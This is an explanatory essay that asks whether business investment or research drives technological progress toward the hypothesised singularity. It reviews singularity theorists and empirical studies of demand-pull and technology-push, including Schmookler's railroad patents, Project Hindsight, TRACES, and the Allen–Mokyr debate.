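# Does business investment or innovation drive technological progress toward the singularity?

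## What the question means and what would answer it

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which technological progress is so fast that human affairs become unpredictable and cannot continue as before. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers discussed the idea for decades, and in 2026 the heads of several technology companies began to speak of it in the present tense. Those who take it seriously disagree about its cause. Some think money and markets drive invention, some think knowledge advances by its own logic and money follows, and others think each drives the other. The answer would help a government that wanted to speed up or slow down progress choose between policies on capital spending and policies on research.

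### Four statements of the idea

The earliest description of the singularity is a single sentence in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the mathematician by his friend. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as they had. Ulam does not mention thinking machines, a date or a cause.

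The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and thought it more likely than not that someone would build it in the twentieth century.

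Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he read von Neumann as still thinking of ordinary progress, which by itself would bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence: intelligent computers, networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Because computer hardware was improving steadily, he said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that people would then have to discard their existing models of the world.

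In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) makes the pace of change central again. He describes the singularity as a period, rather than an instant, in which people merge with their technology. He expects growth before the middle of this century to be so steep that it looks vertical, although the growth rates stay finite.

That last qualification separates two kinds of growth. A technology that doubles in power every ten years grows without limit, but its power is finite on any given date. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the one before (ten years, then five, then two and a half), infinitely many doublings fit within twenty years, and the technology's power passes every bound by that date. Some growth models contain a singularity in this strict sense. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg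 (2009) counted nine meanings of the term and found few writers, if any, who consider literally infinite progress plausible. He argues that such a model can still describe growth well until some factor outside it intervenes.

The meanings of "singularity" also partly conflict. On the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the discussion into three schools, identified with Kurzweil, Vinge and Good. Their modest claims support each other, but their strong claims conflict. If smooth curves allow forecasters to date future inventions, the future is more predictable than Vinge held, and if smarter machines speed up research as Good expected, the curves will not stay smooth. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) later distinguished the thesis of an intelligence explosion from that of a general speed-up of the economy.

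Historical evidence about markets, research and growth bears directly on the causes of a general acceleration. It bears on Good's intelligence explosion mostly by helping to explain how the first ultraintelligent machine would be built. After that, machines do the inventing, and the open question is what still limits them, including whether somebody must keep paying for chips and electricity.

The people who announced the singularity in 2026 did not agree on what it meant. *AI singularity explained* (Shivam) lists several of their announcements. In May Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity in the "foothills" of the singularity, and in July Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said it had arrived. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, also told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund that it had arrived, and *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity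 has begun* (Clark, 2026) refers to its "early stages". By November *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) was reporting a view among Silicon Valley's leaders that AI now drives change too fast for humans to keep up.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus went through the usual definitions of the singularity in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He found that none had been met and complained that the executives never say which one they mean. The two experts interviewed in TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026) used the same test, whether AI systems now improve themselves, but disagreed on the result. Part of the disagreement is about where to draw the line. Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) allowed for this by describing a "soft takeoff" that lasts for years, so that people can dispute when it began and ended.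 We can ask what is driving AI progress without first deciding whether the singularity has begun.

### Invention, innovation, diffusion and investment

A potter who builds the first working kiln with a new kind of flue has made an invention. When the workshop starts selling pots from that kiln, the invention becomes an innovation. Diffusion is the spread of the flue to other workshops, usually slow at first, then quick, then slow again once most potters have one. Investment is the money the owner spends now on bricks, wood and wages in the hope of profit later. The debate about the singularity usually uses "innovation itself" more broadly, to mean the whole advance of knowledge and technique, whoever pays for it.

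Investment and innovation overlap in any company laboratory, where the payroll is investment and the results are innovation, so counting dollars and discoveries separately can't settle the question. The disagreement is over which of them determines how fast technology advances. Would people with modest funds and other motives have produced the same results at about the same time, or would the results not have come until somebody expected a profit?

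Governments, universities and charities also fund research, so proving that progress needs money would not prove that it needs business investment.

### Three candidate answers

The case for investment is that inventors need wages and equipment, and firms pay for both where they expect sales, so the expected market determines how much people invent and in which fields. Vinge makes a version of this case. He argues that every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that a law against it would only ensure that someone else got there first. But the advantages he lists are economic, military and "even artistic", so the rivalry he describes is wider than business. Marcus rejects most of the talk about a singularity but agrees on the motive. He writes that people could still switch AI off, and that greed is the main reason they do not.

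Those who put innovation first reply that money cannot buy a device that nobody knows how to design. On this view, investors choose among possibilities that research has already opened, and the order in which those possibilities open depends on what people have understood so far. The Singularity Institute (now MIRI) took this view of AI. It suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that would need new insight, and that faster hardware alone would not solve it. Good's argument also fits here, since the designer's ability drives his intelligence explosion and the market plays no part. Vinge credits both causes, calling the singularity an inevitable consequence of human competitiveness and of the possibilities inherent in technology.

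Investment and innovation can also reinforce each other. Kurzweil observes that as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, and it improves faster. The computer industry grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars in revenue by 2005, and its research budgets grew with it. Clark described a similar loop in his lecture, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026): better AI helps researchers make discoveries that improve technology and infrastructure, and the improved infrastructure makes even better AI possible. Sandberg reviews a growth model in which past innovation and capital together produce explosive growth, though neither could alone.

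The loop between investment and innovation can also stop when innovation no longer earns enough to justify more spending. In one of the futures that Yudkowsky sketched in 2013, each generation of faster chips accomplishes little more than the last, so Intel has too little incentive to build new factories and progress in chips breaks down.

"Both" is therefore a reasonable but incomplete answer. One link in the loop can be much stronger than the other, and the weaker one may be close to failing.

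### Three senses of "driven by"

Much of the argument arises because people use "drive" for different relations. Suppose a kiln burns ten loads of wood a week and fires ten pots with each load. A potter devises a flue that doubles the pots fired per load. The owner sees that this is profitable and raises the wood supply to eighty loads a week over the next few years.

| Pots fired per week | Old flue | New flue |
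|---|---|---|
| 10 loads of wood | 100 | 200 |
| 80 loads of wood | 800 | 1,600 |

Whether the flue or the wood drove the rise from 100 pots to 1,600 depends on what "drove" means. The flue came first, but the extra wood accounts for most of the measured gain because it supplies three of the four doublings in output.

The question may also be about which of the two would slow progress most if it were cut. The answer then depends on the current state of the kiln. While the chamber has room for more wood, growth stops as soon as the owner refuses to buy more. Once the chamber is full, more wood only cracks the pots, and growth depends on further design work. The test is informative only if the cut is partial, because removing all the wood, or every known way of building a kiln, would reduce output to nothing and show only that both are necessary.

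The gain is also hard to divide into shares. The new flue alone would have added 100 pots and the extra wood alone 700, but together they added 1,500. The remaining 700 can't be credited to either one alone. Counting in doublings removes this remainder because the two factors multiply here. It would not help if the flue saved wood only in very large kilns, because the flue's value would then depend on how much wood the owner could afford.

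Design and fuel are also less separate than they look in the table, because every trial of a new flue burns some wood. An owner who cuts the wood budget may find two years later that the designs have stopped improving as well.

### Compute, FLOP, training and elasticity

In AI, computing power, or compute, plays the part of the wood. A present-day AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the process that sets them. To train a language model, a program takes a passage of text, has the model predict the next fragment, compares the prediction with the actual fragment, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over an enormous body of text.

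Computers train an AI model by doing additions and multiplications, each of which is one FLOP, short for floating-point operation. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each fragment of text. A model with 100 billion parameters and ten trillion fragments of training text would therefore need about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. One chip performing 10^15 FLOP per second would take about 190 years. Ten thousand such chips would take a week if they could run at full speed. Business investment in AI is most visible in these chips and the buildings and electricity they need.

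The algorithm is the structure of the model and the method used to train it. With a better algorithm, a model can reach the same capability using less compute.

Economists measure how strongly one quantity responds to another by its elasticity, the percentage change in the first that results from a one per cent change in the second. While the kiln has room, one per cent more wood gives one per cent more pots, so the elasticity is 1. If the elasticity were 0.5, one per cent more wood would give half a per cent more pots, and doubling the wood would give only about 41 per cent more. Elasticity can therefore be used to estimate how much output would be lost from a small cut in an input. But it can change. Once the kiln is full, extra wood gives no more pots and the elasticity is zero, so an owner who relied on an estimate from the years of expansion would greatly overestimate the effect of adding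 wood.

### Kinds of evidence

Historians can compare the dates of discoveries, patents, spending and sales to see which came first. But the order is weak evidence of cause, because investors act on expectations. An invention may exist only because its backers hoped to sell it, even if it came before any sales.

Episodes in which funding and research moved separately come closer to testing what a cut would do. Funding may dry up while researchers carry on, or increase while their methods stay the same. Kurzweil reports that use of the internet and online commerce grew smoothly through the boom and bust around the turn of the century, while only share prices swung. This is weak evidence that technological progress doesn't depend on money, because equipment bought during the boom kept working after share prices fell, and because Kurzweil tracks the spread of technology rather than its invention.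 A fall in actual spending on research or equipment, lasting long enough for the effects to show, would be a better test.

Growth accounting addresses the share of the gain. Economists take the growth rate of output, subtract the growth rate of each input multiplied by its elasticity, and credit whatever is left to better technique. With capital and labour as the inputs:

growth of technique = growth of output − (elasticity for capital × growth of capital) − (elasticity for labour × growth of labour)

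In the kiln example, wood is the only input and its elasticity is 1. Output doubled four times while wood use doubled three times, so the method attributes the remaining doubling to the flue. That remainder also includes any errors in the other figures, so a wrong elasticity would look like a gain or loss in technique. The method also doesn't account for why the inputs grew. The owner bought the extra wood because the flue made it worth buying, but the method attributes those three doublings to the wood.

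## How markets call forth inventions

Demand-pull is economists' term for the view that invention follows the expected market. Devising a better kiln flue, for example, takes the same work whether builders install it in a hundred kilns or a thousand, but the inventor's reward grows with every kiln sold. If the work costs $2,000 and the inventor earns $10 on each new kiln, the inventor recovers the cost in two years in a town that builds 100 kilns a year, and in about ten weeks in a town that builds 1,000.

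When a market grows, the expected return on improving its products rises. This draws inventors and their backers from other fields, and patents follow once the inventors have had time to work. Larger sales also mean that more customers find fault with the product and think they could improve it. Many firms set their research budgets as a fixed percentage of sales, so those budgets grow too.

### Schmookler's railroads

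In *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge*, the economist Jacob Schmookler (1962) looked for this chain by comparing US patents with investment in railroads, farming, papermaking and petroleum refining. The nearly three million patents were too many to read individually, so he worked with the Patent Office's subclasses, which held about fifty patents each. If at least two-thirds of a subclass seemed to apply to one industry, he assigned the whole subclass to it. This gave him 90,000 railroad patents.

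For about a century, railroad share prices, investment and patents rose and fell together in long swings, most of them lasting 13 to 23 years. Share prices reached their all-time high in 1908, investment in 1911 and patents in 1912. Patents usually reached their highs and lows one to three years after investment. Schmookler gave that lag little weight, because the Patent Office took a year or two to grant a patent and his investment figures recorded when railroads installed equipment, not when they decided to buy it. He concluded only that investment and patents moved at the same time.

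Schmookler tested whether invention drove railroad investment, as it might if a better locomotive made a new line worth building. He listed about 250 important railroad inventions and settled doubtful dates by choosing the earliest possible. The inventions still did not consistently precede investment, but changes in railroad traffic and employment did, by one to seven years. It seems that growing traffic strained the railroads' capacity, the railroads ordered equipment, and inventors responded either to the orders or to the same prospects that had moved the investors, though Schmookler could not tell which.

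His evidence for the other industries was more limited and less consistent. In farming, patents fell after about 1915 while investment in machinery kept rising, though unevenly. In papermaking, he thought major inventions might be driving investment. In all four industries, important inventions came before investment at the start, since people could not invest in railroads, for example, until the railroad had been invented.

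Schmookler also asked the four researchers who compiled his lists of about 1,000 important inventions to note anything that had prompted each invention. Most records contained no such information. The rest nearly always mentioned an industrial problem, and only one or two identified a scientific discovery as the direct stimulus. He wrote that science had been "like a book on a reference shelf", which inventors consulted when they needed it.

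He compared changes in society and changes in knowledge to the two blades of a pair of scissors, because both play an active part in invention. In practice he gave more weight to demand. He argued that the car industry could have come nearly a hundred years earlier if the wealthy of that time had wanted mechanical toys, because engine-driven road vehicles already existed. But the wealthy may have shown no interest because those vehicles were bad, in which case the industry needed better engineering first.

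### Scherer's re-test

Schmookler published a larger test in 1966, which Scherer (1982) summarises in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* and repeats on a much wider sample. Schmookler counted the patents for capital goods (machines and equipment) that each of up to 23 industries could use. Industries that invested more had more such patents, almost in proportion, and the link was strongest when he compared investment with patent applications two years later.

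Scherer studied the 15,112 patents that 443 large American corporations received between June 1976 and March 1977. Four students, most of them trained in chemistry or engineering, examined every patent and recorded which of 245 manufacturing industries it came from and which would use it. The table shows how much of the variation in patents between industries each measure accounts for.

| Patents counted | Compared with | Variation explained |
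|---|---|---|
| Capital goods, by industry of use (Schmookler, 1966) | Investment by that industry | 85–92% |
| Capital goods, by industry of use (Scherer) | Investment by that industry | 54% |
| Materials, by industry of use (Scherer) | Purchases of materials | 15% |
| All, by industry of origin (Scherer) | Sales of that industry | 24% |
| All, by industry of origin (Scherer) | Sales and type of technology | 81% |

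Scherer still found a link between investment and capital-goods inventions, but it was weaker and no longer close to proportional. For materials, the link was weak throughout. The elasticity for capital goods was about 0.69, so an industry with twice the investment had about 60 per cent more patents. Car assembly, car parts and steel invested heavily but drew far fewer inventions than the general pattern predicted. The two-year lag also disappeared, as the patents matched investment in 1974, roughly when the inventors were at work, better than investment in the two years before. Scherer thought this might be chance, or a sign that corporate inventors anticipate demand.

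The last two rows of the table show how invention also depends on the technology an industry uses. Before running any numbers, Scherer sorted the inventing industries by type of technology, such as organic chemistry, electronics or mechanical engineering. Adding this classification to sales raised the explained variation in patenting from 24 to 81 per cent. An extra million dollars of sales went with roughly eight times as many patents in electronics as in mechanical industries. Some of that gap may reflect how readily firms in each field apply for patents, but this alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

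Both men left out inventions with very broad uses. Schmookler excluded motors and bearings because he could not say which industry they belonged to, and Scherer set aside about a third of his patents for the same reason. Their results therefore provide little evidence about general-purpose inventions, such as the graphics chips that video-game players paid for and AI researchers later used.

### An ageing population and new drugs

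Neither study rules out the possibility that invention drives investment, because a good new machine gives firms a reason to invest. A cleaner test needs a market that grows for reasons unrelated to invention. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used the market for drugs taken in middle age, which grew as the American baby boomers aged, regardless of what drug companies did.

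Acemoglu and Linn divided prescription drugs into 33 categories and used surveys from the 1990s to work out what share of its income each age group spent on each category. They applied these fixed shares to the age groups' changing incomes between 1970 and 2000, so the "potential market" for a drug could grow only if its typical users became more numerous or richer. They then compared this potential market with the drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in each category. They allowed for lasting differences between categories and for changes that affected all drugs at once.

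Acemoglu and Linn found that when the potential market for a category of drugs grew by 1 per cent, approvals of new non-generic drugs in that category rose by about 4 per cent. Drugs with an active ingredient new to the American market responded about as strongly, and the response was larger when they compared approvals with the market five years ahead. A drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to get from research to approval, so companies seem to have begun work 10 to 20 years before the customers arrived.

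A fourfold response looks too large. Acemoglu and Linn explain it by showing that actual drug use rose by about 4 per cent for each 1 per cent of growth in the potential market, which would make approvals roughly proportional to use. This step is weaker than the rest, since new drugs may have caused some of the extra use. The main result holds when they control for public research funding and earlier trends, but it depends a good deal on antibiotics. Without them, the estimate for non-generic drugs falls by more than half and is no longer statistically significant.

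A figure in one of their footnotes matters more for the overall pace of technology. When they do not control for changes common to all drugs, a one per cent larger market goes with about 0.2 per cent more non-generic approvals, instead of about 4 per cent. Other things also changed over those thirty years, so the 0.2 per cent figure is not a clean estimate. But it suggests that demand shifted research from one kind of drug to another much more than it increased the total.

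Their model shows how demand and scientific difficulty combine. The best drug in a category earns a profit until a better one displaces it, so the right to sell it is worth its yearly profit divided by the sum of the interest rate and the yearly rate at which new drugs arrive. Companies keep starting research until that value has fallen to the expected cost of inventing a drug. Rearranged, this gives:

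new drugs per year = (yearly profit ÷ expected cost of inventing a drug) − interest rate

With a profit of $100 million a year, a cost of $800 million and interest at 5 per cent, the category gets 0.075 new drugs a year, or one every 13 years. If the profit doubles, it gets one every five years. If the profit stays at $100 million but harder science raises the cost of inventing a drug to $2 billion or more, the right-hand side is zero or negative and no company does the research. The same market can therefore lead to a series of inventions or to none, depending on what researchers know how to do.

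### How prices steer research

Firms respond to other signals besides demand for the final product. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the economist John Hicks argued that a change in the relative prices of labour and capital spurs invention, and that inventors try to economise on whichever has become more expensive. Economists call this induced innovation.

A pottery that spends $60 on wages and $40 on fuel for each batch might choose between two research projects of equal cost. One would cut labour by a tenth, saving $6 a batch, and the other would cut fuel use by a tenth, saving $4. If the price of fuel doubles, the fuel project saves $8 and the owner switches to it. Later economists rightly objected that a firm wants to cut its total costs and has no reason to prefer a dollar saved on fuel to a dollar saved on wages, but after the price rise the same cut in fuel use saves more dollars.

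The best evidence comes from energy. Acemoglu and Linn cite work by Newell, Jaffe and Stavins on the air conditioners sold at Sears, the American department store. Between 1960 and 1980, the typical model became much cheaper but hardly more efficient. In the 1980s, its cost barely changed but its efficiency improved greatly, which Newell, Jaffe and Stavins attributed to higher energy prices. Popp also found that patents for energy-saving technologies rose with energy prices.

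Scherer checked whether industries with fast-rising wages drew more capital-goods inventions and found no such effect. But his count doesn't distinguish labour-saving machines from other machines, so inventors could have shifted toward labour-saving machines without changing the total.

### Mowery and Rosenberg's critique

By the 1970s several studies of individual firms had concluded that market demand was the dominant influence on innovation, and writers on government policy quoted them widely. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979) reviewed these studies in *The influence of market demand upon innovation* and judged their conclusions seriously flawed and in many cases invalid.

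Mowery and Rosenberg's main complaint was that the studies often used "demand" for any need that an innovation met. In economics, demand is the quantity that people will buy at each price. Human needs have no limit, so every innovation that sells meets one, and researchers who look for a need behind each success will always find it. *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success* (Chidamber and Kon, 1993) describes the stricter test that Mowery and Rosenberg proposed, a demonstrable shift in the demand curve. If a town's population doubles, the curve shifts because people want more pots at the old price. If people buy more pots only because a new flue has made them cheaper, the curve has not moved, and the invention caused the extra sales.

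In a 1969 study described by Chidamber and Kon, Myers and Marquis used the term "demand" loosely. Managers gave market factors as the main reason for 45 per cent of the innovations, manufacturing factors for 30 per cent and a technical opportunity for 21 per cent. Myers and Marquis added the first two figures together and reported that three-quarters of innovations responded to demand, although a firm may fix a fault on its own production line without any prompting from customers.

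The choice of cases also biased the results. Most of the studies traced the origins of successful innovations, which by definition had found buyers, and so left out demands that nobody managed to meet. Project SAPPHO, a study from the early 1970s, did include failures, which it paired with successes aimed at the same market. It found that the successful firms had paid more attention to users. Both firms in each pair had seen the same market, so the comparison explains why one succeeded but not why either tried to innovate.

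Hindsight also introduces errors. In a British study of award-winning innovations, researchers gave each other the same sets of facts, asked where each innovation had originated, and got different answers.

Mowery and Rosenberg also pointed out that the studies addressed different questions about very different innovations, so the agreement among them meant less than it seemed to. They objected that this work routinely left out basic research. They accepted that demand is necessary for innovation but denied that it is sufficient, and they feared that governments would take the studies as a reason to stop funding science.

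Schmookler and Scherer avoid part of this critique because they measured what industries actually spent and counted patents whether or not the inventions ever sold. But higher investment doesn't prove that the demand curve shifted, since better or cheaper machines also raise investment. Acemoglu and Linn do identify a shift in demand, because a larger middle-aged population wants more drugs at any given price. However, they counted only drugs that worked well enough to be approved.

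Finkelstein's work on vaccines, summarised by Acemoglu and Linn, avoids both problems. Finkelstein used three changes in American policy that made certain vaccines more profitable: a 1986 fund that insured manufacturers against lawsuits, a 1991 recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B, and a 1993 decision that Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, would pay for flu vaccinations. Companies then began significantly more clinical trials of new vaccines against the diseases concerned. The count of trials includes those for vaccines that later fail.

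### Why a wanted invention arrives only when it does

Schmookler asked people who think that knowledge alone drives technology why inventions appear so long after the knowledge that made them possible, and why only some possible inventions appear at all. Demand is a good explanation for why only some appear. Companies developed drugs for the age groups that were growing, and appliance makers improved efficiency once energy was expensive. Demand also helps explain the delay, because a larger market gives people more reason to hurry once an invention is feasible.

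Demand for an invention cannot make it possible. People wanted to cure infections for thousands of years before anyone had an antibiotic, and a desire that hardly changed can't explain when the cure came. In *Induced technological change and the history of Medicine*, Mokyr argues more generally that the more people know about a subject, the more readily they can adapt their techniques to new circumstances. He had earlier used similar reasoning to question whether demand caused the Industrial Revolution, since people had presumably always wanted to live better.

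The balance may also shift as a technology ages. Kim and Lee (2009), in *Measuring the role of technology-push and demand-pull*, studied the market for computer memory chips and concluded that supply-side advances matter more at first and demand matters more later. This agrees with Schmookler's finding that an industry's founding inventions come before its investment. But it is not strong independent support, because the balance in Kim and Lee's model depends on buyers' sensitivity to price, which they assume grows as a technology matures.

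A market could still control the timing of inventions indirectly if it also prompted the science they need. Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021), in *Market Size and Research*, tested this with Medicare Part D, which extended public insurance for older Americans to prescription drugs in 2006 and so enlarged the market for the drugs they use. They found no causal effect of market size on biomedical research over the following decade, though ten years may be too short for science to respond.

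## How research produces technology that no market asked for

If bigger markets do little to speed up science, other forces must set its pace. According to the technology-push view, researchers learn something new, the discovery makes a device possible, and buyers later find uses for it. Chidamber and Kon give the examples of lasers, photocopiers and microelectronics, whose developers had at best an immature market in mind. When IBM was developing the computer, it underestimated the eventual market by many orders of magnitude.

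A market can also exist already but play no part in the discovery. Food companies had long wanted a cheaper sweetener than sugar, but when Casey searched forty years of journals and trade records, he traced high-fructose corn syrup to medical research on how cells process food.

### Bush's case for public research

Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed the American government's research office during the Second World War, made the classic statement of technology-push. In *Science—the Endless Frontier*, Bush (1945) told the president that basic research, which scientists do "without thought of practical ends", is the "pacemaker of technological progress". It builds a fund of knowledge that inventors later draw on. Many of the people who developed radar, for example, had spent the years before the war studying the atomic nucleus.

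Bush also argued that industry would not pay for this research, because nobody can predict which investigations will be useful and firms work under constant commercial pressure. Economists later added that a firm captures only part of the benefit. Suppose a discovery costs $10 million and earns fifty firms $2 million each. The total benefit is ten times the cost, but no single firm would fund it.

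Spending in the 1930s fitted this argument. Annual research spending by industry and government, nearly all of it applied, rose from $140 million in 1930 to $309 million in 1940, while spending by universities and research institutes rose from $25 million to only about $36 million. Bush proposed a federal programme that would start at about $10 million a year and grow to $50 million.

His own examples complicate the case. He admitted that American industry advanced quickly in the nineteenth century by using European science, so a country can prosper for a long time on discoveries made elsewhere, as long as somebody makes them. Research made penicillin possible, but it went from the laboratory to mass production in a fraction of the usual time because the government urgently wanted it for wounded soldiers.

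People came to associate Bush with the "linear model", in which basic research leads to applied research, then development, then sales. According to *RIP*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, the idea is much older than Bush and comes from a long cultural habit of ranking intellectual work above other kinds of work.

### Project Hindsight and TRACES

In the 1960s the US Department of Defense, which had spent about $10 billion on science and technology since the Second World War, tried to find out which research had proved useful. Its teams examined 20 military systems, including missiles, torpedoes, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. They listed what was new in each system compared with its predecessor and traced each novelty back to "events", occasions when somebody had a new idea and tested it. They documented 710 events, all after 1945.

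In a 1967 summary, Sherwin and Isenson, who oversaw this work, classed 91 per cent of the events as technology and 9 per cent as science. Only 0.3 per cent, or about two events, came from undirected science, their term for research with no practical goal. Nearly 95 per cent addressed a recognised defence need.

*Project Hindsight* (1969), the full account by the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, contains even stronger evidence that demand drives research. About 60 per cent of the events behind the Minuteman II missile, and 41 per cent of those behind the Lance missile, took place after development began. The Lance project started on an assurance that the necessary knowledge already existed. It did not, and engineers did the missing research because the missile needed it.

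The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, commissioned *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES. The study followed five innovations back to their origins: magnetic ferrites (ceramics used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (a way of trapping short-lived molecules in frozen gas). The researchers found that all five originated in work with no practical mission.

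| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Department of Defense | National Science Foundation |
| Cases | 20 military systems | 5 mostly civilian innovations |
| What the researchers traced | Improvements on an earlier system | The first working version |
| How far back they looked | To 1945, about 20 years | To the 1850s |
| Share of events from undirected research | 0.3% | About 70% |

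Much of the gap comes from how far back a study looks. In Project Hindsight, basic research aimed at a particular problem was used in a weapon about nine years after the idea, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. A study that looks back only 20 years will therefore include most of the directed research but miss much of the undirected research.

Counting only events from the 20 years before each innovation would have cut the share of undirected research in TRACES from about 70 per cent to roughly half. Of every 100 events, about 70 were undirected research, 20 were research for a known purpose and 10 were development. About 70 per cent of the undirected events and 38 per cent of the purposeful ones happened at least 20 years before the innovation. That leaves about 21 undirected events, 12 purposeful ones and at most 10 of development.

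Half is still far more than 0.3 per cent, so the window can't be the whole explanation. The Hindsight teams counted only what separated a new weapon from the one before it, which left out everything both weapons relied on, such as Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations. The TRACES researchers chose new devices and stopped at their first appearance, which left out the years of improvement afterwards. They also had looser rules for what counted as undirected. Both studies gave each event equal weight, so the transistor counted for no more than a minor refinement.

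Looking back over a long period also biases the result, in favor of science, because almost any invention can be traced to some scientific discovery if the historian goes back far enough. Chidamber and Kon saw the same pattern in the wider literature, where researchers who asked managers about recent projects found that demand mattered most, and those who used long histories or national statistics found that science did.

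The sponsors also had an interest in the results. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, accuses the National Science Foundation of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit Hindsight. The foundation's five hand-picked successes are a poor sample. Hindsight is also weak evidence against basic science, because its teams never set out to examine basic science. Sherwin and Isenson wrote that their results did not call into question the value of undirected science over 50 years or more. They thought such science reached engineers mainly through textbooks, handbooks and university courses, after others had condensed it into general theory.

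The two studies are therefore compatible. Undirected research seems to determine what engineers can attempt several decades later, and demand directs most of the work of turning those possibilities into a particular missile or drug. Supporters of demand-pull cite the transistor because the telephone company AT&T wanted smaller, more efficient switches. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering cited it to defend basic science, doubting that people who knew no quantum physics could have invented it, however much they wanted a better amplifier.

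### Inventions made more than once

If knowledge determines when inventions appear, several people should reach the same invention at about the same time, as soon as its parts exist. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently, including calculus, the theory of natural selection and the telephone. Ogburn and Thomas argued that an invention combines elements that a culture already has, so once people had both boats and steam engines, somebody was going to build a steamboat.

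Robert Merton, another sociologist, took the argument further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 involved two discoverers and 51 involved three. Merton suspected that many apparently single discoveries were also multiples, because scientists who learn that somebody has beaten them usually drop the work and leave no record of it.

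Chance could produce many of these coincidences. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, about 184 apples are grabbed by two people, 80 by three or more, and 368 by no one. Apples grabbed by two people outnumber those grabbed by exactly three by three to one, close to the ratio in Merton's count. So multiple discovery can be common even when researchers miss over a third of the discoveries within their reach. Researchers can still make the missed discoveries in later years, so these are more likely to be delayed than permanently lost.

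Shared demand is another possible explanation. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the American patent office on 14 February 1876. Both had been trying to send several telegraph messages along one wire at once, which would have been worth a great deal to the telegraph companies. They had the same electrical knowledge and the same commercial goal, so we can't tell from the coincidence whether knowledge or demand mattered more.

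Cases in which only demand or only knowledge changed are more useful. In 1886 Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium cheaply, by passing a strong electric current through a molten mixture. Manufacturers had wanted cheap aluminium for decades, but the dynamo had only recently made large currents affordable. Calculus and natural selection also point to knowledge rather than demand, since there was no market for either.

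Simultaneous invention shows that individual inventors, and the investors behind them, are often replaceable. If Bell's backers had withdrawn, the world would probably still have had a telephone in the 1870s. But simultaneous invention does not show what would have happened if everyone funding telegraph work had withdrawn.

### Why the Industrial Revolution began in Britain

Economic historians have a similar dispute about the Industrial Revolution. Robert Allen applies the theory of induced innovation to a whole economy in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009). He argues that Britain had unusually high wages and cheap coal, so machines that replaced workers and burned fuel became profitable there first.

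Allen's best evidence concerns the spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine of the 1760s that let one person spin many threads at once. The jenny needed no new science. Allen calculated that buying one earned about 38 per cent a year in England and 2.5 per cent in France, and lost money in India. By about 1790 England had some 20,000 jennies and France about 900. The early steam engine also fits Allen's argument. It burned so much coal that hardly anyone outside a coalfield could afford to run it, and it spread to places with expensive fuel only after British engineers had spent decades making it more efficient.

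These figures better explain where people used the machines than why anyone invented them. The wage data are also disputed. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider examined records of hand spinners' pay and output for *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* (2019) and found that spinning was low-paid work, done mostly by women and children, and that wages had not risen much before the jenny arrived. If they are right, Allen's argument fails for spinning, where it looked strongest, though his argument about coal is unaffected.

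Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, attributes technological progress mainly to what he calls useful knowledge. In *The Enlightened Economy* (2009), he describes a culture in which natural philosophers, engineers and craftsmen wrote to each other, published what they knew and expected to use it to improve the practical arts. As this knowledge became broader and easier to consult, inventors could work out why a technique succeeded and build on it, instead of finding one improvement by chance and then stopping.

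The steam engine is also good evidence for Mokyr. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 condensed steam under a piston so that the weight of the atmosphere pushed the piston down. Nobody in Europe knew that air exerts such pressure until experimenters demonstrated it in the mid-seventeenth century. Coal had been cheap at the mines long before that, although London's growing demand had led to deeper mines and worse flooding. Historians still disagree about how much of the science Newcomen, an ironmonger, had learned.

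Many inventions of the period also had little to do with British wages. Smallpox vaccination saved lives. Chlorine bleaching came from a gas discovered in Sweden and a process worked out in France. But if the new knowledge circulated throughout Europe, it cannot by itself explain why Britain industrialised first. Mokyr argues that Britain led because it had more craftsmen who could build what others had only described.

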